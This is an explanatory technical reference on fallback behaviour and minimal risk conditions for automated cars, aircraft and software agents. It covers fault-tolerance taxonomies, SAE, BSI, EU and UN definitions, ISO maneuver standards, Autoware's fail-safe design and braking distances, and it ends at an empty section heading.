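# Minimal risk conditions in automated cars, aircraft and software agents

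## What a fallback has to reach: safe states on the road, in the air and in software

In safety engineering, a fallback is what a system does when it can no longer perform its normal task or has left the conditions it was designed for. An automated car falls back by bringing itself to a stop, in a state that road standards call a minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it must keep flying under control until it lands. Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools, for example by running code, changing records or sending payments. Their usual fallback is to be shut down. OpenAI told two members of the US House of Representatives that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", as Reuters reported in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

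### One fault in three settings

Take a single fault, a main computer that freezes and sends no further commands.

When the automation fails in a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, the car covers 33 metres every second with nobody steering. If nothing else on board reacts, it holds its last course until the road bends or the traffic ahead slows, and then it crashes. But the brakes can stop the car in seconds, and it needs no computer to stay stopped.

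If the computer freezes on an uncrewed multirotor at 600 m, the aircraft falls, because the computer was keeping it level and it has no wings to glide on. The fall would take 11 seconds in a vacuum and somewhat longer in air. In 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones in a light show fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour. Radio interference was blamed, rather than a frozen computer, and nobody was hurt. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, who describe the incident in Aerospace Testing International (2026), point out that an aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road. Its software has to find a landing place, assess the danger to people and buildings nearby, and fly there, possibly with the fault still present.

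Suppose the fault occurs in a software agent that has paid twenty of forty supplier invoices. Nothing falls or collides. An hour later, twenty suppliers are still waiting, and the bank will carry out any instruction it has already received whether or not the agent is running. It may also be a while before anyone checks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines such systems by their ability to pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision.

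How safe it is to stop depends on the vehicle. Koopman and Wagner write in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges* that the usual strategy is to have redundant components cross-check each other and to shut down any system that misbehaves. That works well for lifts and trains. A stalled car engine is safe much of the time, but not when the car is accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder. Shutting down is least suitable for aircraft, which must keep operating long enough to land at a diversion airport.

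A frozen computer is also the easiest version of the fault to handle. Koopman and Wagner note that many faults produce wrong output instead of a clean crash, and no fallback can begin until something detects the error. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that in aircraft, too, a missing function is easier to detect than an erroneous one. One arrangement they examine puts a simple, highly assured monitor beside a complex machine-learned component. When the monitor detects a problem, it switches to a backup, which may match the original or offer only a "limp home" capability. The monitor is the weak spot because someone has to specify unsafe behaviour in advance, which is hard to do completely for machine-learned functions.

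### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have used terms such as "fail-operational" so loosely that two papers can differ on whether a fail-operational car finishes its trip. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) surveyed the automotive literature and proposed stricter definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They start from the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". A system is unsafe by this definition when its risk exceeds the level people accept.

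The taxonomy then assigns each combination of faults *f* an operability value *o(f)*. The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide that function, and −1 otherwise. When the value is 1, the taxonomy completes the classification by comparing available performance with nominal performance.

| Regime | *o(f)* | What happens |
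|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1 | No fault; at least nominal performance |
| Fail-operational | 1 | A fault, but still at least nominal performance |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | A fault, and performance below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | The function ceases and the system moves to a well-defined condition |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | The system cannot maintain a safe state |

A combustion engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because the driver can continue at reduced speed. An automated car that ends its trip early and stops somewhere acceptably safe is fail-safe.

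Each label applies to a system under a particular combination of faults. The same car might be fail-operational after losing one camera and fail-unsafe after losing both of its power supplies. To call a whole car fail-safe without qualification, its makers would need to know every fault combination that can occur, which Stolte and colleagues concede is difficult. They also leave open whether faults in real, complex systems can be divided so neatly, and industry has yet to validate the scheme in series development.

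Aviation uses "fail-safe" differently from the automotive taxonomy. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, describes fail-safe design as assuming that any single component may fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and ensuring that no such failure is catastrophic. It lists redundancy that enables continued function as one technique. An airliner that flies on safely after an engine failure is therefore fail-safe under the FAA guidance, but in the automotive taxonomy it is fail-degraded, or fail-operational if it loses no required performance. The automotive senses apply from here on.

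### Why a car needs working parts in order to stop

A car gives up its function when it stops, but stopping well still requires driving. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with Safe Halt, an emergency stop system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the car drives normally, its main driving software continuously produces a trajectory for the trip and an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along that path. Safe Halt uses the emergency path and a list of obstacles from an independent sensing system to compute a speed profile that avoids a collision. A selector then forwards either the normal or the emergency trajectory to the steering and brakes, depending on the health of the subsystems.

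If the main software fails so badly that its own value is −1, the selector switches over and the car follows the emergency path. The value for the automated driving system as a whole is still 0, provided that the stopping place is a safe state. The selector itself must be fail-operational, because if it froze, it could keep forwarding commands from the failed software. No choice of trajectory helps a car whose steering and brakes have both failed.

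In their other example, two electric motors push on the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free state, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B alone can deliver the full torque that the car requires, the steering is fail-operational; if it delivers less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Two fail-safe motors can therefore provide fail-operational steering, which in turn helps make the whole car fail-safe. Koopman and Wagner observe that even aircraft consist largely of components that fail by stopping, with enough redundancy to keep flying, which is one reason commercial aircraft have at least two jet engines.

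A car can also stop more crudely, with much less equipment in working order. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) deals with power failures that rule out further safe driving, and relies on brakes whose fail-safe state is closed. The car then stops without any plan for where. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe earlier simulations that several of them ran, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this strategy can be unsafe.

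### What makes a state neutral

A car driving normally in its lane is in a safe state by the definition above, and so is an aircraft in cruise. A fallback needs more than that, because the system entering it has just lost some capability. "Neutral safe state" is this reference's own term for a state that is low in risk, can be reached from normal operation, and lasts without any further function having to work.

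The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, cited in a survey by Stolte and colleagues, calls a real-time system fail-safe only if it can identify a safe state and reach it quickly after a failure. Two automotive textbooks in the same survey also require the system to stay in that state until some additional measure, such as an external reset, releases it.

A car parked off the carriageway with its brake on is usually in a safe state. The brake holds with the power off, passing traffic poses little danger, and the car can get there in a short drive using the surviving parts described above. A stop in a live motorway lane is even easier to reach and lasts just as long, but the risk is too high. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that such a stop is usually not considered safe, whereas a stop on the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. They add that even a shoulder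 stop may not stay safe if the traffic around it changes, so whether the state lasts depends on the surroundings as well as the brake.

An aircraft can begin circling within moments, and in clear air the risk may be low, but it cannot circle indefinitely. Propulsion and control have to work throughout, and the energy on board runs down. Circling is therefore a time-limited holding state, safe only while some resource lasts. The aircraft's neutral state is on the ground with its motors off, and it has to keep flying to get there. The contrast with the car is partly one of degree, because both need working parts to come to rest. The car needs them for a short manoeuvre, while the aircraft needs them until it has landed.

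A halted program does best on the tests where the aircraft does worst, because an operator can often halt it with one command and a dead process stays dead without further effort. It is less clear that the halted state is low-risk. Kopetz insists that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer controlling it. For an automated car, that object is the car. For an agent, it is the bank account, the database or whatever else the agent has been changing, and ending the process does not put any of these into a known state. A program that only calculates, and that nobody is waiting for, passes all three tests. An agent, however, may already have taken irreversible actions, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) says permanently reduce the set of outcomes still reachable. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that buffered output and outstanding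 work can still affect an application after the run that produced them has been aborted.

For software, the low-risk test also has to count lost money, corrupted records and interrupted services as harm. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, limits harm to physical injury and damage to people's health, so by that definition the half-finished invoice run is harmless unless somebody gets hurt.

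### Adding up the risk of a fallback

Often no available state passes every test, and a designer has to choose among imperfect ones. The following formula, again a device of this reference and not part of any standard, sets out what to compare:

*total fallback risk = risk of getting there + (hazard rate in the state reached × time spent there) + risk of leaving it*

Risk here means expected harm, which is each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, added up across all outcomes. To add them, every severity has to be measured in the same unit. Stolte and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that risk should rise when either probability or severity rises.

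The risk of getting there runs from the start of the fallback until the system reaches a safe state, and includes the chance that it never does. A car that brakes hard in its lane stops sooner than one that crosses to the shoulder, but it risks a rear-end collision. For an aircraft diverting to an airport, nearly all of the risk is in getting there.

The risk of staying in a fallback state is its hazard rate, the expected harm per minute, multiplied by the minutes spent there. This time resembles what the FAA calls "at risk time", the period during which an aircraft may be subject to a failure's effect. The multiplication assumes a steady hazard rate, which is acceptable for a car on a quiet shoulder but wrong for an aircraft that can circle only until its battery runs out, when the hazard rate jumps.

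A system also has to leave its fallback state, which is easy to forget because a stop looks final. Kröger and Brettin list what can go wrong when a remote operator tries to move a stranded car: the connection may drop, the faulty vehicle may swerve into the next lane, and its movement may confuse drivers who expected it to stay put. An aircraft in a holding pattern still has to land with whatever fault sent it there, and a halted agent may resume in surroundings that have changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on web tasks with lasting side effects and found that even capable ones often carried on with stale assumptions after an interruption. The interruptions were changes of instruction by users, not shutdowns, so the result is at most suggestive for agents resuming after a halt.

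The closest published work to the formula is *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021), which argues for a hierarchy of stopped states to suit different degradations. According to Kröger and Brettin's report of the paper, whether such a state is acceptable depends on how often the car resorts to it, how risky the position is, and the rate at which someone resolves it. The riskiness of the position corresponds to the hazard rate, and the resolving rate determines how long the car stays there. If help clears stops at an average rate *μ*, the mean stay is 1/*μ*, and a steady hazard rate *h* gives an expected risk of *h*/*μ* for the stay. The formula leaves out frequency because it describes a single fallback. Multiplying the total by the number of fallbacks a year gives the yearly risk for a fleet, so a mild fallback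 that triggers every day can do more harm than a dangerous one that triggers once in ten years.

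## How road standards define the state a car must reach

The best-known definition of the minimal risk condition comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 is a voluntary glossary that sets no requirements for cars. European legislators have since put very similar words into binding rules, where vague wording matters more.

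### The line between level 3 and level 4

The April 2021 edition of J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". At the end of the fallback, either the user or the automated driving system can put the car in this condition. Its purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The word "stopped" was new in that edition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the older SAE wording, "a condition" with the same purpose, which did not require the vehicle to be stopped.

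The levels differ in who has to reach this condition. At levels 1 and 2, a human drives with assistance, so the human must reach it. A level 3 system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. When it fails or leaves that domain, it alerts a person, the "fallback-ready user", to take over. It can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert, and the person then decides whether to drive on or stop. A level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. So must a level 5 system, whose ODD has no limits.

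Some level 3 cars can pull over on their own, but only when there is a clear shoulder beside them. SAE International still classifies these cars as level 3 because they cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition throughout their operational design domain (ODD). A level 4 system must reach one whenever necessary.

SAE is much less strict about where a level 4 car stops. The minimal risk condition may vary with the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the circumstances at the time. The car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes first, or even drive itself back to its depot. In one of SAE's examples, a car loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition, but SAE doesn't say where the car ends up.

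The vehicle may also make a cruder stop, braking to a controlled halt in its path, if a level 3 user never responds or if some catastrophe leaves the driving system unable to control the car. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and classes it as a function of the vehicle, outside the automated driving system. A car stopped in its lane has therefore reached a minimal risk condition if a level 4 system stopped it, but has carried out a failure mitigation strategy if it braked because its level 3 user was asleep.

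The British standards body, BSI, keeps a public vocabulary for automated vehicles that includes every earlier version of each definition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) shows that the first version, from January 2020, described a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". In June 2020, ten months before SAE published its own "stable, stopped" wording, BSI changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. BSI widened "crash" to "collision or other loss" in 2022 and added a note in 2023 to cover remotely operated vehicles. Its definition still differs slightly from SAE's because it covers only trips that cannot continue, while SAE's also covers trips that should not. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies can still drive, so it fits SAE's wording better.

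The change of June 2020 also made the definition easier to meet, since it no longer requires the risk to be minimal, although the name still includes that word. Under the earlier wording, an engineer had to compare the states the car could reach and pick the one in which a collision was least likely. Now the engineer only has to show that a stop is less risky than some alternative, and neither BSI nor SAE specifies which alternative to use. Almost any stop, even one in the middle lane of a motorway, is less risky than travelling at 120 km/h with nobody steering.

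### Smith's objection

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work appears among J3016's references, took up this problem in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can achieve in its present circumstances, then a system that by design can only brake in its own lane achieves the condition every time it does so. It needs no human to do this, so it would be level 4. Yet a car that stops when its driver ignores a request to take over, without reliably getting to the shoulder, has long been the standard example of level 3. Every system that reliably comes to a halt would then be level 4, and level 3 would be empty. The definition of level 4 would be a tautology, because it would require only that a system achieve what it can achieve.

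To remedy this, Smith splits the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. In each of the three cases he works through, a level 4 car ends up in an active lane with its hazard lights flashing, calling for help.

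| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A deer strike destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

A car with a broken driveshaft may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, however well its driving system works. The blizzard stops human drivers and automated cars alike. After the deer strike, the engine, steering and brakes still work and the road has a shoulder, but the car stops in its lane because the driving system can no longer detect whether the way across is clear. By Smith's standard, the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best it could do at that moment.

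One way to write this down, which is this reference's own shorthand, uses *R* for the total fallback risk of the best available stop:

*shortfall of the driving system = R(attainable) − R(expected)*

A fully working driving system can reach every stop that a damaged one can, so the shortfall is never negative. It is zero in the driveshaft and blizzard cases and positive in the deer case. J3016 refers only to the first term on the right side of the equation, so it does not capture the shortfall.

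A human driver blinded in a deer strike or having a heart attack would also stop in the lane. Smith accepts the comparison only up to a point, because engineers can give a car spare sensors but nobody can redesign humans. He wants this kind of event to count as a failure, but adds that it does not necessarily deserve blame, since safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail.

He derives a minimum requirement from the expected condition. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car must stop outside any active lane, unless the surroundings or a part of the vehicle other than its driving system prevent it. The requirement is the same however well the system is designed. If the main power supply fails and the manufacturer left out a backup, the requirement still applies and the car fails to meet it. The requirement also distinguishes level 4 from level 3, because a level 4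 developer promises that the system will reliably meet it, while a level 3 developer leaves that to the human.

J3016 partly supports Smith. SAE holds that a level 3 car may be unable to reach a minimal risk condition when the road has no shoulder. If stopping in the lane always counted as a minimal risk condition, the missing shoulder would make no difference. SAE seems to mean something like the expected condition when it separates the levels, and the attainable condition when it describes what a level 4 car may do.

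SAE's partial answer is the failure mitigation strategy. When a level 3 car brakes in its lane because nobody took over, SAE attributes the stop to the vehicle, so the driving system has not reached a minimal risk condition and the car stays at level 3. This works only if one can distinguish the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, and SAE concedes that in practice the two may share hardware and software. A manufacturer could presumably reassign the same braking routine from one to the other and change the car's level without changing how the car behaves.

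Smith's proposal depends on the same line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which he calls its big disadvantage. He asks whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same actuator. The question is harder when a manufacturer designs all of a vehicle's systems together from the start. He responds that J3016 already draws this line, so his proposal adds no new difficulty. This is a fair reply to SAE, but a regulator enforcing the floor would still have to decide which parts belong to the driving system.

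### The case for letting the condition vary

Where a car should stop depends on the vehicle, the road and the fault. In one BSI example, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. In another, a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (the laser sensor that measures distances ahead) might stop immediately.

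Both can be right when judged by total fallback risk. For the motorway car, standing in a live lane is very dangerous and crossing to the shoulder with a minor fault is not, so the longer maneuver is safer overall. The shuttle is in slow traffic, where a stationary vehicle is less of a hazard, and it could hit a pedestrian if it kept moving without its forward sensor. A rule that sent both vehicles to the roadside would therefore make the shuttle more dangerous.

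Smith and BSI may agree on what the shuttle should do, since Smith writes that a system unable to reach the expected condition should still reduce risk as far as it can. They differ on what to call the result. BSI presents the shuttle's halt as an example of a minimal risk condition. Under Smith's minimum requirement, a halt in an active lane would be a failure of the driving system, because the damaged lidar is part of that system and the street did not prevent a better stop.

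The floor seems somewhat coarse here, because it depends on whether the car is in an active lane but not on how fast traffic in that lane is moving. On a narrow city street, a shuttle in perfect order might do better to stop in its lane than to squeeze in among parked cars and cyclists. Smith's exception applies when the surroundings *prevent* a stop outside the lane, but it's unclear whether it also applies when they only make such a stop the worse choice. The floor could instead be the lowest-risk stop that a working system could make. But an inspector can check whether a car is in a lane by looking, and would need a risk analysis to check whether it had made the lowest-risk stop.

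Kröger and Brettin use the flexible definition, under which a minimal risk condition is the state with the least risk in the current situation, and they warn that this state is not necessarily safe. The definition sets a lower standard for poorly equipped cars. The fewer backup components a car has, the worse its best available stop after a fault, yet that stop still meets the definition. This makes the definition a sensible guide for software that has to choose a stop with whatever still works, but a weak test of whether the manufacturer built a good enough car.

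### The European Union's definition

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Like SAE's similar wording, this doesn't specify what the risk is compared with. The regulation's separate definition of the maneuver is more demanding. It requires the car to stop "in a safe condition" and equates that with the minimal risk condition. Together, the two definitions imply that a stop that reduces risk is also safe, but the deer strike shows that it may not be.

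The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An approval authority could use this definition as a benchmark to ask whether a fleet's stops leave people worse off than human driving would, though the benchmark applies to overall risk and not to any particular stop.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left both definitions unchanged. It adds detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must go directly to a minimal risk condition when it recognises that it is damaged or being misused. It does not have to do so if it only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position, and then confirms that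 it is still inside. The rules specify quite exactly when the car must stop, but the state it must reach is still loosely defined.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules take the form of two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says both apply the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own law. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains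 that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of GTR No. 26, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) called it a draft in a notice dated 30 July 2026. Countries that are party to the treaty have six months from that date to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

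Both instruments replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". The drafters were still replacing the old terms in the last weeks before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because the SAE and EU definitions, and BSI's since June 2020, require only that the risk be lower than it might have been, not that it be the lowest available.

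The regulations specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state looks like. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance meant to help with this. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If this passage stays in the final text, a stop in a live lane can qualify, and Smith's floor will not be part of the rules.

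His tautology matters less here because the UN drafters classify driving features by whether they need a fallback user who takes over on request. ADSF-1 features do, and ADSF-2 features do not. As AUTOCRYPT describes the rules, a car with an ADSF-1 feature must check that its user is ready before handing over control. If the user is missing or does not respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. SAE does not require this of a level 3 system, which may leave it entirely to the human. Since the UN rules require cars of both kinds to be able to stop unaided, that ability does not distinguish the two classes, and even a very loose definition of the stop cannot merge them.

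Whether the two kinds must stop equally well is less settled. In April 2026 SAE objected to a statement in the draft guidance that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. SAE's replacement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), requires both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving their ODD. Because they need only aim to do so, a car that tries to reach the shoulder but gets no further than its lane could still meet this requirement. Days later, experts recommended dropping another passage, on how the two kinds might differ in their fallbacks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that the working group had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate.

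### Stops that nobody has to report

The UN framework requires manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and report certain occurrences, including a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In April 2026, SAE pointed out gaps in this requirement, in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers do not have to report when a car achieves the condition but stops in an unsafe location, and the text does not define an unsafe stop location. They also do not have to report when a car gets into conflicts with other traffic during the fallback, if it eventually stops.

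Smith's third case falls into this gap. A car that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer and halts in a motorway lane has achieved a mitigated risk condition, so there is no failure to report under this heading. Some other reporting duty may apply if another vehicle hits it, but if traffic steers around it until help arrives, the authorities may never hear of it. In terms of total fallback risk, this heading covers the car that never comes to rest. It omits close calls on the way to the stop and the danger of standing in a bad place, and that danger accounts for most of the risk that a loose definition allows.

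The gap matters more because the UN rules rely less on tests with strict pass or fail criteria than on audits of the manufacturer, its written safety case and monitoring in service, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Reports from the road are therefore an important check on whether the safety case was right. SAE was describing the text as it stood in April. Amendments finalised in June changed some of the fallback and data recording requirements, but the summary of them lists no new duty to report unsafe stops.

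An approval authority might still find a minimum standard elsewhere in the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Such a driver would not normally stop in a motorway lane if the steering worked and the shoulder was free. If authorities apply the comparison to fallbacks as well as to ordinary driving, the resulting requirement would be close to Smith's expected condition. This reading is possible but not yet established.

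### What the definitions take for granted

SAE, BSI and the EU include stopping in their definitions of a minimal risk condition, and under the proposed UN guidance the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. They leave open where the car stops, how it gets there (such as by braking in its lane or steering to the shoulder) and, mostly, what happens next. All four rely on the car being able to stop. Even when the driving system has failed completely, J3016's last resort is a controlled stop in the car's path.

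The assumption is reasonable for cars, but it makes the definitions harder to apply to aircraft than the older ones were. Under SAE's wording before 2021, an aircraft circling with a fault on board might have counted as being in a minimal risk condition, because its pilot or software chose to circle to reduce the risk of a crash. The wording since then requires the aircraft to have landed.

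## How an automated car carries out the stop

A minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. The International Organization for Standardization covers the maneuver in its own standard, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). The standard describes it as an automated driving system's last countermeasure, used only when the system can't continue driving. A car that pauses for bad weather while still within its ODD is not performing a minimal risk maneuver.

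In ISO's state diagram, the car begins in normal operation. A triggering event starts the maneuver, during which the driving system is still in control. Once the car has stopped, it is in the minimal risk condition. It can then move to "sustained standstill management", which keeps it where it is, or to manual driving. After the maneuver has started, the system cannot return to normal operation by itself. A sensor that fails for a second and then recovers can therefore end a trip, but the car will not alternate between stopping and driving on.

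### Noticing that something is wrong

ISO lists three kinds of trigger: a failure in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, a risk of leaving the ODD, and a level 3 user who doesn't take over when asked. It doesn't specify how a car should detect failures and decide to start the maneuver, because there are so many triggers and the industry hasn't agreed on how to classify them.

Kröger and Brettin have tried to classify the reasons an automated car might need to stop. Their list of nearly 30 includes a failed power supply, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the driving. One group consists of events the designers never considered, which are presumably also the hardest to detect. They worked through five of the reasons with a small group of experts, using yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. In most cases the car could start the maneuver safely and reach a stop.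 In some it would have kept driving, breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, so the two researchers ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Because these were brainstorming sessions, they cannot show how often a real car would miss a trigger.

### Asking the driver first

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding rules for automated lane keeping, which drives a car on motorways and similar roads while a driver stays available to take over. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. *UN R157* (2026), a proposal at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), would exempt lane-keeping systems that already have approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving.

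When the system detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the rules, it must immediately issue a "transition demand", a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It must escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the maneuver may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. Until then the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the braking system, the car may begin the maneuver at once.

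At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 300 metres in those 10 seconds. The wait can be much longer if the driver is asleep. The system checks for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and may take up to 30 seconds to determine that the driver is unavailable. It may then warn the driver for another 15 seconds before it has to issue the transition demand. With the final 10 seconds, the car may travel for 55 seconds, or 1.65 km, before it starts to stop. This delay is tolerable because the driving system is still working.

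### Three ways to stop

ISO 23793-1 classifies maneuvers by where the car stops, and sets requirements for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). A planned Part 2, which ISO registered as a project in August 2024, covers the road-shoulder stop (type 3).

The table lists what each stop needs. It draws on the sensing rules in Regulation No. 157 and on the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, which distinguished only between parking out of traffic and stopping in the car's path.

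| Stop | What must still work | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes, with enough power or stored energy to apply them; stability while braking | Loss of the brakes; a bend in the road |
| In-lane stop | The above, plus steering and forward perception of the lane | Loss of steering; loss of the forward sensors |
| Road-shoulder stop | The above, plus perception to the side and rear, propulsion, indicators and a larger power reserve | Loss of side or rear sensors; a broken axle; too little reserve power; no shoulder; no gap in traffic |

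At motorway speed, a straight stop is suitable only where the road is very nearly straight. If a car travels 112.5 metres in a straight line while the road curves with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up 6.3 metres to one side of its lane's path, which is nearly two lane widths.

The consortium's examples of faults that rule out parking include a steering or brake actuator that doesn't respond to commands correctly, redundant sensors that give conflicting readings, and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. Traffic can also prevent parking, because a car on reserve power in a stop-and-go queue may run out of power before it reaches the roadside. The consortium therefore wants every car to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, whatever else it is attempting.

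According to ISO, the driving system should choose the type of stop that best reduces risk, given the state of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The aim is to stop as safely as possible, even if that takes longer, and the car may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in its lane. ISO also allows the system to switch to another type of stop during the maneuver.

Autoware, an open-source platform for automated driving, shows how a program can organise this choice. Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes a gate through which all driving commands pass. When the software detects an abnormality, its fail-safe module selects a maneuver and switches the gate from the normal commands to those of the maneuver. The three standard maneuvers are a comfortable stop, in which the car brakes quickly but not harshly; an emergency stop, in which it brakes as hard as it can; and a pull-over,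 in which it moves to the side of the road before stopping. If one maneuver fails, the software generally switches to another. It can switch from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop, but not back.

Other programs can also request a maneuver and later cancel the request. They have to identify themselves so that Autoware can tell their requests apart. If Autoware has itself detected an abnormality, it may be unable to follow the requested strategy.

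Throughout, the software reports one of four states: no maneuver, operating, succeeded or failed. Autoware defines "succeeded" to mean that the vehicle is in a safe condition, but a car stopped in a live lane may not be. An operator watching a fleet would therefore need to know where the car had stopped as well as its reported state.

### Stopping distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after a time *t* = *v*/*a* and a distance *d* = *v*²/(2*a*). Regulation No. 157 sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² during the maneuver, though the car may brake harder for very short periods, for example to alert the driver with a jolt, or after a severe failure. From 30 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 meters.

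The regulation also sets a minimum distance at which the forward sensors must detect other road users. The distance depends on the highest speed the manufacturer declares for the system.

| Speed | Time to stop at 4 m/s² | Distance at 4 m/s² | Distance at 5 m/s² | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 4.2 s | 35 m | 28 m | 46 m |
| 108 km/h | 7.5 s | 112.5 m | 90 m | 106 m |
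| 130 km/h | 9.0 s | 163 m | 130 m | 150 m |

At the two higher speeds, a car with the minimum range could not stop at 4 m/s² for a stationary obstacle that had just come into view, but it could at 5 m/s², the rate on which the regulation bases the ranges. The gentle stop is therefore safe only as long as a second function is ready to interrupt it. If braking at 5 m/s² is not enough, the regulation calls for an emergency maneuver, with full braking if necessary. ISO likewise has collision avoidance running in parallel with the minimal risk maneuver and independently of it.

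If the driver ignores the transition demand, the 10-second wait is added to the time the car takes to stop. From 30 m/s, the whole sequence takes 17.5 seconds and 412.5 metres, even if the car never leaves its lane. When the system knows in advance that it will have to give up control, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that the car could stop before getting there.

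### How long the shoulder takes

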